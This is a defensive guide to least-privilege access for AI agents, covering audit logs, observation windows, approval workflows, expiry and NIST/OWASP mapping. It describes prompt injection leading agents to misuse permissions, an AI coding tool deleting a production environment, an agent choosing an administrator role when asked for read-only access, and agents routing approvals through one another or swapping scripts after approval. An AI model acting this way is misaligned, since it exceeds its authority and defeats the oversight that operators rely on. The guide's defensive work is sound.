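The most important gap for agents is that AWS reports the last use of individual management actions, such as creating or deleting a resource, but not of actions on the data inside one. An agent that reads stored files would show up as a user of the storage service, but the report would not show which data actions it used. AWS's *Why didn't my CloudTrail logs capture IAM user activity?* classifies reading a stored file as a data event, so an operator has to check that CloudTrail, the account's activity log, records those events too. The operator also needs individual log entries to work out which resources an agent needs, as AWS's *Example scenarios for using last accessed information* explains.

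AWS doesn't track `iam:PassRole`, the permission to assign a role to a service, so its absence from a list of recently used actions doesn't mean it is unused. An agent with this permission may be able to start a service that has far more access than the agent's own role.

A tool's definition of "used" can also mislead. AWS's data on service use includes refused attempts, and Google counts a permission as used if a program checks whether it has that permission. An operator who runs negative tests under the agent's role can therefore make unused access look active. Marking test sessions in the log lets the auditor exclude them, but the providers' reports still include them.

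AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* says that the service checks its findings every 24 hours and closes a finding once the access is used. This keeps the list of unused permissions tidy, but if a prompt injection leads the billing-support agent to use a permission that has been idle for six months, the warning disappears just when an auditor should see it. The operator needs a separate alert for the first use of an idle permission.

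Google's tool is more cautious about removing permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, a machine-learning model predicts which unused permissions an account will need later, based partly on which permissions other users use together. The tool keeps those permissions in the role it recommends. It may also recommend a ready-made role that still contains many unused permissions. It skips roles granted under a condition, so a grant with an expiry date may get no usage analysis. It never applies a recommendation by itself.

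### How long to watch before removing access

An agent may need a permission for an unusual task that hasn't come up yet. If a share *p* of tasks needs the permission, and tasks are independent of each other, the chance that it stays unused through *n* tasks is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

Access that 1% of tasks need has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 tasks, and a 5% chance of not appearing in 300. To bring the chance below some limit *α*, an operator has to watch at least

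*n = ln α / ln(1 − p)*

tasks. When *α* is 5%, this is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

| Share of tasks that need the access | Chance of no use in 100 tasks | Chance of no use in 300 tasks | Tasks needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Under 0.01% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 2,995 |

The number of days needed depends on how busy the agent is. If the billing-support agent handles 20 tickets a day, it reaches 299 tasks in 15 days. An agent with one task a day needs about ten months. A fixed 90-day report covers the same period for both agents, but access that 1% of tasks need has a 40% chance of going unused in that time with the second agent and practically no chance with the first.

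The operator has to choose *p* and *α* based on what would happen if the agent lacked the access. For a permission whose absence delays a reply by an hour, a 37% chance may be acceptable. A permission to stop a faulty payment run, even one unused for years, needs a much longer observation period or an owner who can explain why the agent has it.

Real tasks also aren't independent. An operator learns little about other kinds of ticket from three hundred tickets about the same outage, and the agent won't use a permission for year-end statements between February and April, however many tickets come in. The window should therefore cover the longest cycle in the agent's work. When the agent's model, code or tools change, the operator should restart the count, because the new version may work differently.

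The risk grows when an operator removes many permissions at once. Suppose an agent has 20 permissions, each needed independently in 1% of tasks. After 300 tasks, there is a 63% chance that at least one is still unused. After about 600 tasks, that chance falls to 5%.

The strength of this evidence also depends on how many excess pairs the agent started with. Suppose the original billing-support agent, with its 127 excess pairs, also had five pairs that were each needed in 1% of tasks. If it never used the excess pairs, its unused pairs after 100 tasks would be those 127 plus, on average, 1.8 of the five. Only about one in 70 would be necessary. If an earlier clean-up had left just two excess pairs, nearly half of the unused pairs would be necessary. The first clean-up of an over-permissioned agent is therefore fairly safe even with a short log, while later ones need longer windows and more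 care.

### Access that the agent used but didn't need

Removing everything in *G \ U* still leaves any excess access the agent happened to use, and agents sometimes choose broader tools than they need. If the billing-support agent once read the orders table for convenience, the log alone won't show that the permission is unnecessary.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that sometimes two different sets of permissions are each just enough for a task. The log shows only the set that the agent used.

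An operator can test whether a task needs a permission by removing it and running the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the rule files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. A model lists the permissions that the file's instructions call for. Aletheia then runs the same task from the same starting state, once with all the permissions and once with each one removed. If the results pass the same functional tests with and without a permission, the task didn't need it.

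In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the rule file also contains an instruction to upload an archive to another machine. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the machine, so Aletheia makes one full run and three restricted runs. If the renamed function works in all four, the task needed none of the three permissions.

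Aletheia flagged all 314 rule files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones, averaging 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. The test suits these attacks well because the injected requests were unrelated to the developer's task, but a working agent's unneeded permissions are often closer to its task. A run may also fail because the model's behavior varies rather than because a permission is missing, so an operator should repeat the runs.

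Overlapping grants cause two problems. First, removing permission to read one file has no effect if the agent can still read the whole folder, so Aletheia first checks that the removal really takes access away. Second, if an agent can find the same data in two tables, it passes the test when it loses access to either one but fails when it loses access to both. The operator should therefore remove one permission, then test the next against the reduced list.

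Each test result applies only to the task tested. An operator could rerun a sample of recorded tickets on a staging copy, but the sample, like the log, can miss a grant that is rarely needed.

### Removing a grant reversibly

A trial removal limits the damage if the operator has misjudged a permission:

1. Save the grant exactly as it stands, with its owner and the reason for it.
2. Between tasks, replace the permission with a refusal that sends an alert, and start new sessions so that no old sandbox keeps the access.
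3. After each refusal, compare the request with the task. If the task needs the access, restore it for that task and reconsider the removal.
4. Delete the grant after a second window without a legitimate request.

In step 2, the agent should still see the tool. If the operator deletes the binding, the model may never try to use the tool, and the lack of calls would look like proof that nobody needs it. A wrapper that refuses and logs every call avoids this problem.

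Many companies make the second window too short. According to *Is AWS Access Analyzer a Solution for Unused Identities?*, a post by the access-management software vendor Sonrai Security, most disable an unused identity, wait a week and later delete it. At 20 tasks a day, a week is 140 tasks, and access that 1% of tasks need has a 24% chance of going unused in that time. If the operator had already watched 300 tasks, the chance of it going unused in both periods is about 1%. Whoever has authority over the grant can then decide whether to delete it.

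### Events to investigate between audits

An agent's first use of a permission is worth reviewing, particularly if the agent had completed thousands of tasks without it. If the need is rare but legitimate, the reviewer can record it so the next audit doesn't flag the permission for removal.

Repeated refusals can come from a grant that is too narrow, an injection or an unlabelled negative test. Because agents often repeat a refused call, the auditor should count distinct combinations of action and resource as well as attempts. Fifty refusals for the same table may come from one task that keeps retrying, whereas one refusal for each of fifty tables looks more like a search for something to exploit.

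Access outside the task is harder to spot because the platform allowed it. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) addresses the same problem in hospitals, which often give staff wide access to patient records and rely on logs to catch misuse. One hospital system logged over 4 million accesses in a week, too many for people to read. The paper proposes finding a reason for each access automatically, so people review only those without one. For the billing-support agent, the reason for a lookup can come from the customer number in the ticket system, which the per-call check also uses.

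Another option is to learn normal behaviour from the log. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) describes OPMonitor, which compares leftover excess permissions with a baseline learned this way. It can cover permissions that nobody wrote a rule for, but if the agent had been reading the orders table unnecessarily from the first day, the baseline would include those reads.

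Incomplete logs also cause false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia describe a replay study in which the monitor caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps.

### Tracing a violation through a graph

An alert shows the auditor one suspicious action, but the cause may lie in an earlier session or another agent. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM that connects the evidence. It is named after a "bill of materials", a list of a product's components. Agent-BOM shows what an agent could do, as a reach graph does, and also records what the agent did and what led to it.

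| Part of the graph | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Static nodes | The agent and its model, prompts, tools, skills, code and long-term memory |
| Runtime nodes | Outside input, goal, context, reasoning, decision, action and observed result |
| Edges | Links between components, from one step to the next, from an action to the tool it calls, and from one agent to another |
| Attributes | Facts about nodes and edges, such as the source of a message, the permitted scope, and whether a user confirmed an action |

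An audit rule has four parts: a node or edge where the audit starts, a path to follow backward, a path to follow forward, and conditions that decide whether the path is a violation. For privilege abuse, the audit starts at a reasoning node where the agent claims unverified authority. It follows the edges backward to find where the claim came from, then forward to see whether the agent acted on it. The rule reports a violation if the claim came from a bad source, such as a forged message, and the action exceeded the agent's permitted scope.

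In the test of this rule, an agent sent an email without the required user confirmation. The backward path led from the agent's reasoning to a stored memory, which an earlier step of the audit had traced to a message from a malicious agent. The forward path led to the email tool, which could evidently send without confirmation. An auditor with only the tool's log would have seen a normal email sent at a user's request.

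Li and colleagues built the graph for OpenClaw, an agent system that can use files, email and other tools, with GPT-5 as the model. They staged four attack scenarios covering ten categories of risk, and in each scenario the graph connected the source, action and effect. This shows the method can work, but the evaluation included no harmless runs and reported no error rates, so it doesn't show how many violations the rules would miss or how many false alarms they would raise.

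The method also depends on what the platform records. If the log omits a memory write, the backward path stops there. The privilege rule starts from the model's stated reasoning, which may not be the real reason for the action. It also compares the action with a permitted scope that somebody has to supply. If the operator has approved access to all 25 tables, the rule does not flag a read of the orders table.

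Shah and Kathrotia measured error rates for their own records, which also let an auditor trace an action back to its source. They used 120 harmless runs and 120 with planted faults. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while the full records revealed 98.3% and identified the step that caused them. Neither produced a false alarm. The faults came in six equal groups, each 16.7% of the total, so the low score for tool logs probably reflects the choice of faults. Shah and Kathrotia also designed the records to capture these kinds of faults.

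The absence of false alarms in 120 runs is weak evidence that they are rare, for the same reason that an unused permission is weak evidence that the agent doesn't need it. If the true false alarm rate were 2.5%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 120 runs. At 20 tickets a day, that rate would mean an average of one false alarm every two days.

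## Approving, renewing and withdrawing grants

An audit can show that a grant is too wide, but somebody still has to decide whether to narrow it. That person needs to know why the agent has the access, and the reason is easiest to write down before the agent gets it.

### What a request should state

A request should state the agent's task, the full name of each resource, the actions the agent needs to take on it, the owner and the expiry date. It also has to explain which step in the task requires each action on each resource. A reviewer can check "read `accounts` to find the customer's last payment" against the task, but "needs customer data" is too vague to check. The owner should be a named person with a deputy, because a team may be disbanded, leaving nobody to answer questions about the grant.

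The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the requester's description. This includes the names that each wildcard matches today, a comparison of the policy with its previous version, the results of negative tests and, for a renewal, the log of what the agent used.

The billing-support agent's record might look like this before and after review:

| Field | As requested | As approved |
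|---|---|---|
| Task | Help with billing tickets | Read a billing ticket, look up its customer, draft a reply for staff to check |
| Grants | `read tickets/*`, `read, write accounts-db/*`, `write drafts/*` | `read tickets/billing`, `read accounts`, `write drafts/billing` |
| Pairs | 130 | 3 |
| Reason | Needs support data | One step of the task for each pair |
| Conditions | None | Look up only the customer number in the ticket system; network closed |
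| Owner | Support team | Billing team lead, with a named deputy |
| Expiry | None | 2 March 2027 |
| Evidence | One successful run | Three required actions succeeded; the platform refused five forbidden ones |
| Approver | The developer who built the agent | The manager responsible for support data, 2 March 2026 |

The reviewer in this example asked which step needed each grant. No step changes a table, so the reviewer refused the 25 table-write grants first. The developer had requested every ticket queue because customers sometimes choose the wrong one, and the reviewer replied that staff already move those tickets. The record should include the refused grants and the reasons, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to work out the answer again when another developer asks for the same queues.

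Agents may also draft requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and an automatic check caught the mismatch.

### Who may approve

Separation of duties means that nobody may both propose and approve the same sensitive action. The best approver for a grant is usually the person responsible for the resource, because they know what it contains and who is allowed to see it.

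Agents shouldn't approve grants at all. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing (2026) in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, agents can defeat separation of duties by routing approvals through one another. Agents also shouldn't hold credentials that let them approve grants. On GitHub, a job that can write to pull requests may also be able to approve them, so no agent should have write access to pull requests in the repository where the company keeps its grants.

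A company could set the number of approvals according to what a change adds:

| Change | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Removes access | None, once tests show that the agent still works |
| Adds read access, or permission to write drafts that staff check | One |
| Lets the agent change or delete production data, pay, or publish | Two |
| Lets private data reach a wider audience | Two |
| Lets the agent edit grants or pass them on | Two, one from the security team |
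| Removes an expiry date or another condition | The same number as a new grant |

The fourth row depends on the agent's whole list of grants, so the request has to include the ones it already holds.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services had an outage involving its AI coding tool, Kiro. The press accounts are based on a Financial Times article, which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. According to a summary of the article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

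Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The misconfigured control was a role, and the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. In its public statement, Amazon didn't identify which permission was too broad, and according to TechRadar, it never published its internal report.

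The number of incidents is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported at least two outages, while Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to Gizmodo, the newspaper also reported that the earlier incident didn't affect any customer-facing AWS service, so the two accounts might be compatible, but the public evidence doesn't confirm that they are.

Amazon and the newspaper disagree much less about the access itself. The Decoder reports, again citing the Financial Times, that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval before making changes, which AWS would normally require. Letting an agent inherit a person's access is a familiar error.

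Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The role would have allowed the deletion whoever requested it, but that doesn't show that an engineer with the same role would have chosen to delete the environment.

Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, and The Decoder also mentions staff training. Amazon's statement doesn't specify whether a colleague reviews the access once or each change. If a colleague reviews only the access, an agent can still delete an environment months later without anyone reviewing that decision.

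### How carefully people review

A second reviewer helps only if they read the request. The best measurements of how people review requests come from permission prompts, which ask a user to approve an agent's next action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

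Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, the classifier that Anthropic now uses in place of most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. But even if they had caught several times as many commands, they would still have missed many dangerous ones. Auto mode isn't a substitute for narrow grants, since it did worse than four other defences in *Ajar*'s test of unnecessary access.

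In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Over three quarters of the survey's respondents also checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely, while 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. This is a reasonable way to prevent damage, but it would miss the billing-support agent's leak, which begins with a read of the orders table.

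Some prompts give even a careful reader too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user who approves the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` also approves whatever code is in the file. A request for a grant should therefore describe the effect, such as "can publish to the help site", alongside the technical name.

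Users do better with larger decisions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This favours asking users to judge a whole task and its list of grants rather than each command, although plans differ from permission requests in many ways, and users may reject a plan because they dislike the design.

### Rules that postpone the decision

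Writing rules in advance doesn't help if the rules leave the decision for later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. Those who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things, blocked about 20 percentage points less.

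The group with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they saw (66.8%), while the group that decided on each action individually approved 40.3%. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Yet participants with standing rules felt no less in control than the others.

Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, and the designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show what caused the extra approvals. It does show that "ask" gives no protection unless someone is prepared to refuse. A reviewer who is unsure about a grant should refuse it or approve it for a short period, rather than leave the choice to whoever is at the keyboard.

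Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the user's answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that matched users' choices 94.4% of the time when it was confident. But a program that approved every prompt in Claude Code would match 97% of users' decisions. The paper's user study found that people still grant agents too much access, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. A model trained on such decisions may learn to grant too much access too.

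### Approving once for many runs

Users who tire of prompts often turn one approval into a standing rule. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

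NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* rejects reusing one approval for actions that would otherwise break the sandbox's rules, such as opening a new network connection. The company's AI Red Team writes that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control" and recommends a separate approval each time. Its main concern is prompt injection. A user may approve a connection when the agent has read only the user's own files, but that approval would still apply after the agent read a malicious web page.

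Asking every time brings back the fatigue, which NVIDIA also warns about. Its answer is to make such requests rare through four levels of rules:

1. The company forbids access to critical files outside the agent's workspace, and no user can override this.
2. The agent may read and write inside its workspace without asking, except for configuration files.
3. The company allows specific further operations that the work needs.
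4. The platform refuses everything else unless a user approves the individual case.

The exception in the second level protects the grants. An agent that can edit the file listing its permitted commands can approve its own access. NVIDIA therefore wants only people to edit such files, with no option for a user to approve an agent's edit.

A capability grant covers many runs, so the reviewer needs to work out the worst call it permits. With `read accounts`, that call reads a row in one table, and the reviewer can ask who might see the row afterwards. The worst call is harder to work out for permission to run any Python command, which is limited only by the sandbox and the agent's other grants.

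The sensible default for the billing-support agent is no prompts. The platform allows the agent's three pairs and refuses everything else, and a developer who needs more submits a request.

### Grants kept as reviewed code

Many companies already keep their software in a repository where a colleague reviews each change, and they can store their grants in a file there too. A developer makes a request by proposing a change to the file, automatic checks compare it with the previous version and run the negative tests, and a reviewer approves it. The platform should then accept grants only from the approved file.

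An approval has to apply to exactly what the reviewer saw. Jing built a system that separates the software that proposes an action from the parts that approve it, carry it out and audit it. An early version tied each approval to a description of the action, so an agent could get a script approved and then replace it. When the part that runs the script also checked that the script's contents hadn't changed, the system blocked 90.3% of attempts to tamper with an approval, up from 61.3%. Another early version let an agent use the same approval twice.

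A standing grant has to work many times, but the approval that puts it in force should cover only one deployment of one exact file. Any later edit to that file should need a new approval.

Jing also measured how often disguised forbidden commands got through, using 117 commands that could actually run:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
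| Simple check of the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full approval system without the operating-system sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same system with the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

An operator needs both the approval system and the sandbox because each has gaps. The approval system missed some commands because a file can have several names, and the sandbox caught many of these by controlling access to the file itself. But when Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, five of 66 took effect. Three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, where the sandbox allows changes, and another deleted a file on a different disk volume, which the sandbox failed to protect.

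The 7.7% needs some caution because it comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Real runs gave a similar rate, 7.6%, but different attacks succeeded. The table has no configuration with the sandbox alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding the approval system. The study also had no human approver. It assumed the agent would grant its own request whenever the system asked for approval, so a careful person might have stopped more attacks.

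Every refusal of a legitimate task happened because the approval system allowed changes in a temporary folder and other places outside the sandbox's limits. A company can avoid this by generating the approval and sandbox settings from the same file of grants.

### Expiry and periodic renewal

Even a well-reviewed grant needs an end date, because tasks change and folders gain new files. Companies have long handled this problem for employees through access reviews, also called recertification, in which managers periodically confirm or revoke their staff's permissions.

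Access reviews produce poor results. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten experts how much access in medium and large organisations is excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. They also cite a real case in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they checked. If both figures applied to 1,000 permissions, about 228 would be excessive and reviewers would revoke 12, leaving about 216 excessive permissions even if every revocation was correct. The figures come from different sources, and the first is an estimate, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

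*To authorize or not authorize* (2014) attributes the difficulty of access reviews to scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. More frequent reviews can add to the difficulty. Baumer and colleagues report that some organisations required to review access yearly do so quarterly, because they expect some of the reviews to fail for lack of participation. Kern also concludes, in a dissertation on identity and access management, *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (2026), that access reviews take considerable effort and have a limited effect.

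Baumer and colleagues asked 102 participants, mostly students, to review permissions in a fictitious marketing department. Some saw "accept" already selected for every permission, some saw "reject", and some saw neither. The default significantly changed how much they revoked and could save time and frustration, but the researchers concluded that improving the overall quality of the decisions would take more than changing the default.

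An expiry date works like a default of "reject", because access ends unless somebody renews it. It will also end some access that an agent needs, so the owner should get a reminder well before the date and a report of what the agent has used. The owner should then state the reason for each pair again instead of pressing "renew all". Nobody is likely to do this for 1,300 lines if ten agents have 130 pairs each, but with three pairs each there are only 30 lines.

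The time before a grant must be renewed can depend on how much harm it could allow. Permission to pay, publish or delete might expire after three months, and ordinary read access after a year. A change of owner, task or model should prompt an earlier review, since the recorded reasons for the grant may no longer hold.

### Emergency access and retirement

During an outage, an engineer may need to give an agent more access within minutes. Preparing an emergency grant in advance is safer than letting the engineer write one under pressure. The prepared grant should list the resources it covers, expire automatically after a few hours, and alert a second person as soon as someone activates it. That person can review it the next day if waiting for the review would prolong the outage. In the earlier example of drift, an emergency grant would have expired the same evening in June instead of lasting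 until October.

An agent shouldn't be able to activate emergency access for itself, because a prompt injection with a false report of an outage could trick it into doing so.

When a company retires an agent, deleting its code leaves the grants in place. The owner should work in this order:

1. Stop new tasks and end every running sandbox, including warm ones.
2. Remove the agent's grants, its role if no other agent uses it, and any policy on a resource that names the agent.
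3. Remove other agents' permission to call it.
4. Replace every password, key or token that the agent could read.
5. Repeat the test of its required actions under the old identity, and confirm that the platform now refuses all of them.

The company should keep the record and the logs but not reuse the agent's name. If a new agent is also called `billing-support`, a forgotten policy for that name could give it access that nobody approved.

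### What a delay costs

Every approval delays somebody's work, and people who wait too long look for ways around the process. *How users bypass access control*, which studied 118 people in a multinational company, notes that those who make security decisions often don't see the consequences of poor access control. Anthropic describes one customer, Gusto, where frequent prompts were pushing engineers towards switching off the permission checks entirely. Anthropic also reports that auto mode's users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes, but this may be because the most productive teams adopted it first.

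A second review is worth its cost if

*p × c × L > D*,

where *p* is the chance that the change would cause an incident, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the problem, *L* is the loss from the incident, and *D* is the cost of the delay and the reviewer's time.

Suppose one change in 200 would cause a $50,000 loss, so the expected loss is $250 per change, and each review costs $80. A reviewer who catches half the problems saves $125 per change on average, so the review is worthwhile. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the saving is $34, which is less than the review costs. The experiment tested prompts, not grant reviews, so a real reviewer may do better or worse, but a less attentive reviewer would still catch fewer problems.

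This is a reason to send reviewers fewer requests. If the company requires two approvals for every small change, each change raises *D*, and *c* probably falls, including for the changes that could do serious damage. This is partly why removing access needs no approval in the table above.

### NIST and OWASP requirements

Most of this process follows rules that companies already apply to people. The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, whose rule on least privilege also covers programs that act for users. OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a verification standard for AI systems in 2026.

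| Requirement | Matching step for agents |
|---|---|
| NIST AC-6: allow only the access that assigned tasks need | A reason for each pair of action and resource |
| NIST AC-6(7): review privileges periodically and remove those no longer needed | Expiry dates and renewal |
| NIST AC-5: separate duties | The requester can't approve the grant |
| NIST AC-2(2): automatically end temporary and emergency accounts | Emergency grants that end after a few hours |
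| NIST AU-9: protect audit records from changes and deletion | Records that the agent can't edit |
| OWASP AISVS C9.5.3: enforce access decisions in application logic or a policy engine, never in the model | The platform checks the grant outside the model |

NIST lets each organisation decide how often to review permissions, and it doesn't set a target for how many excessive permissions a review should find. A company could therefore review on schedule, revoke 1.2% of its permissions each time and still appear to comply. It can learn more about how well its reviews work by planting a few excessive grants on dummy resources beforehand and counting how many the reviewers remove.

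The OWASP rule that Jing cites clearly excludes written instructions as an access control. It is less clear whether a separate classifier such as auto mode counts as a policy engine. It is safer to let the classifier refuse calls that the grants allow, but not to let it approve calls that the grants don't cover.
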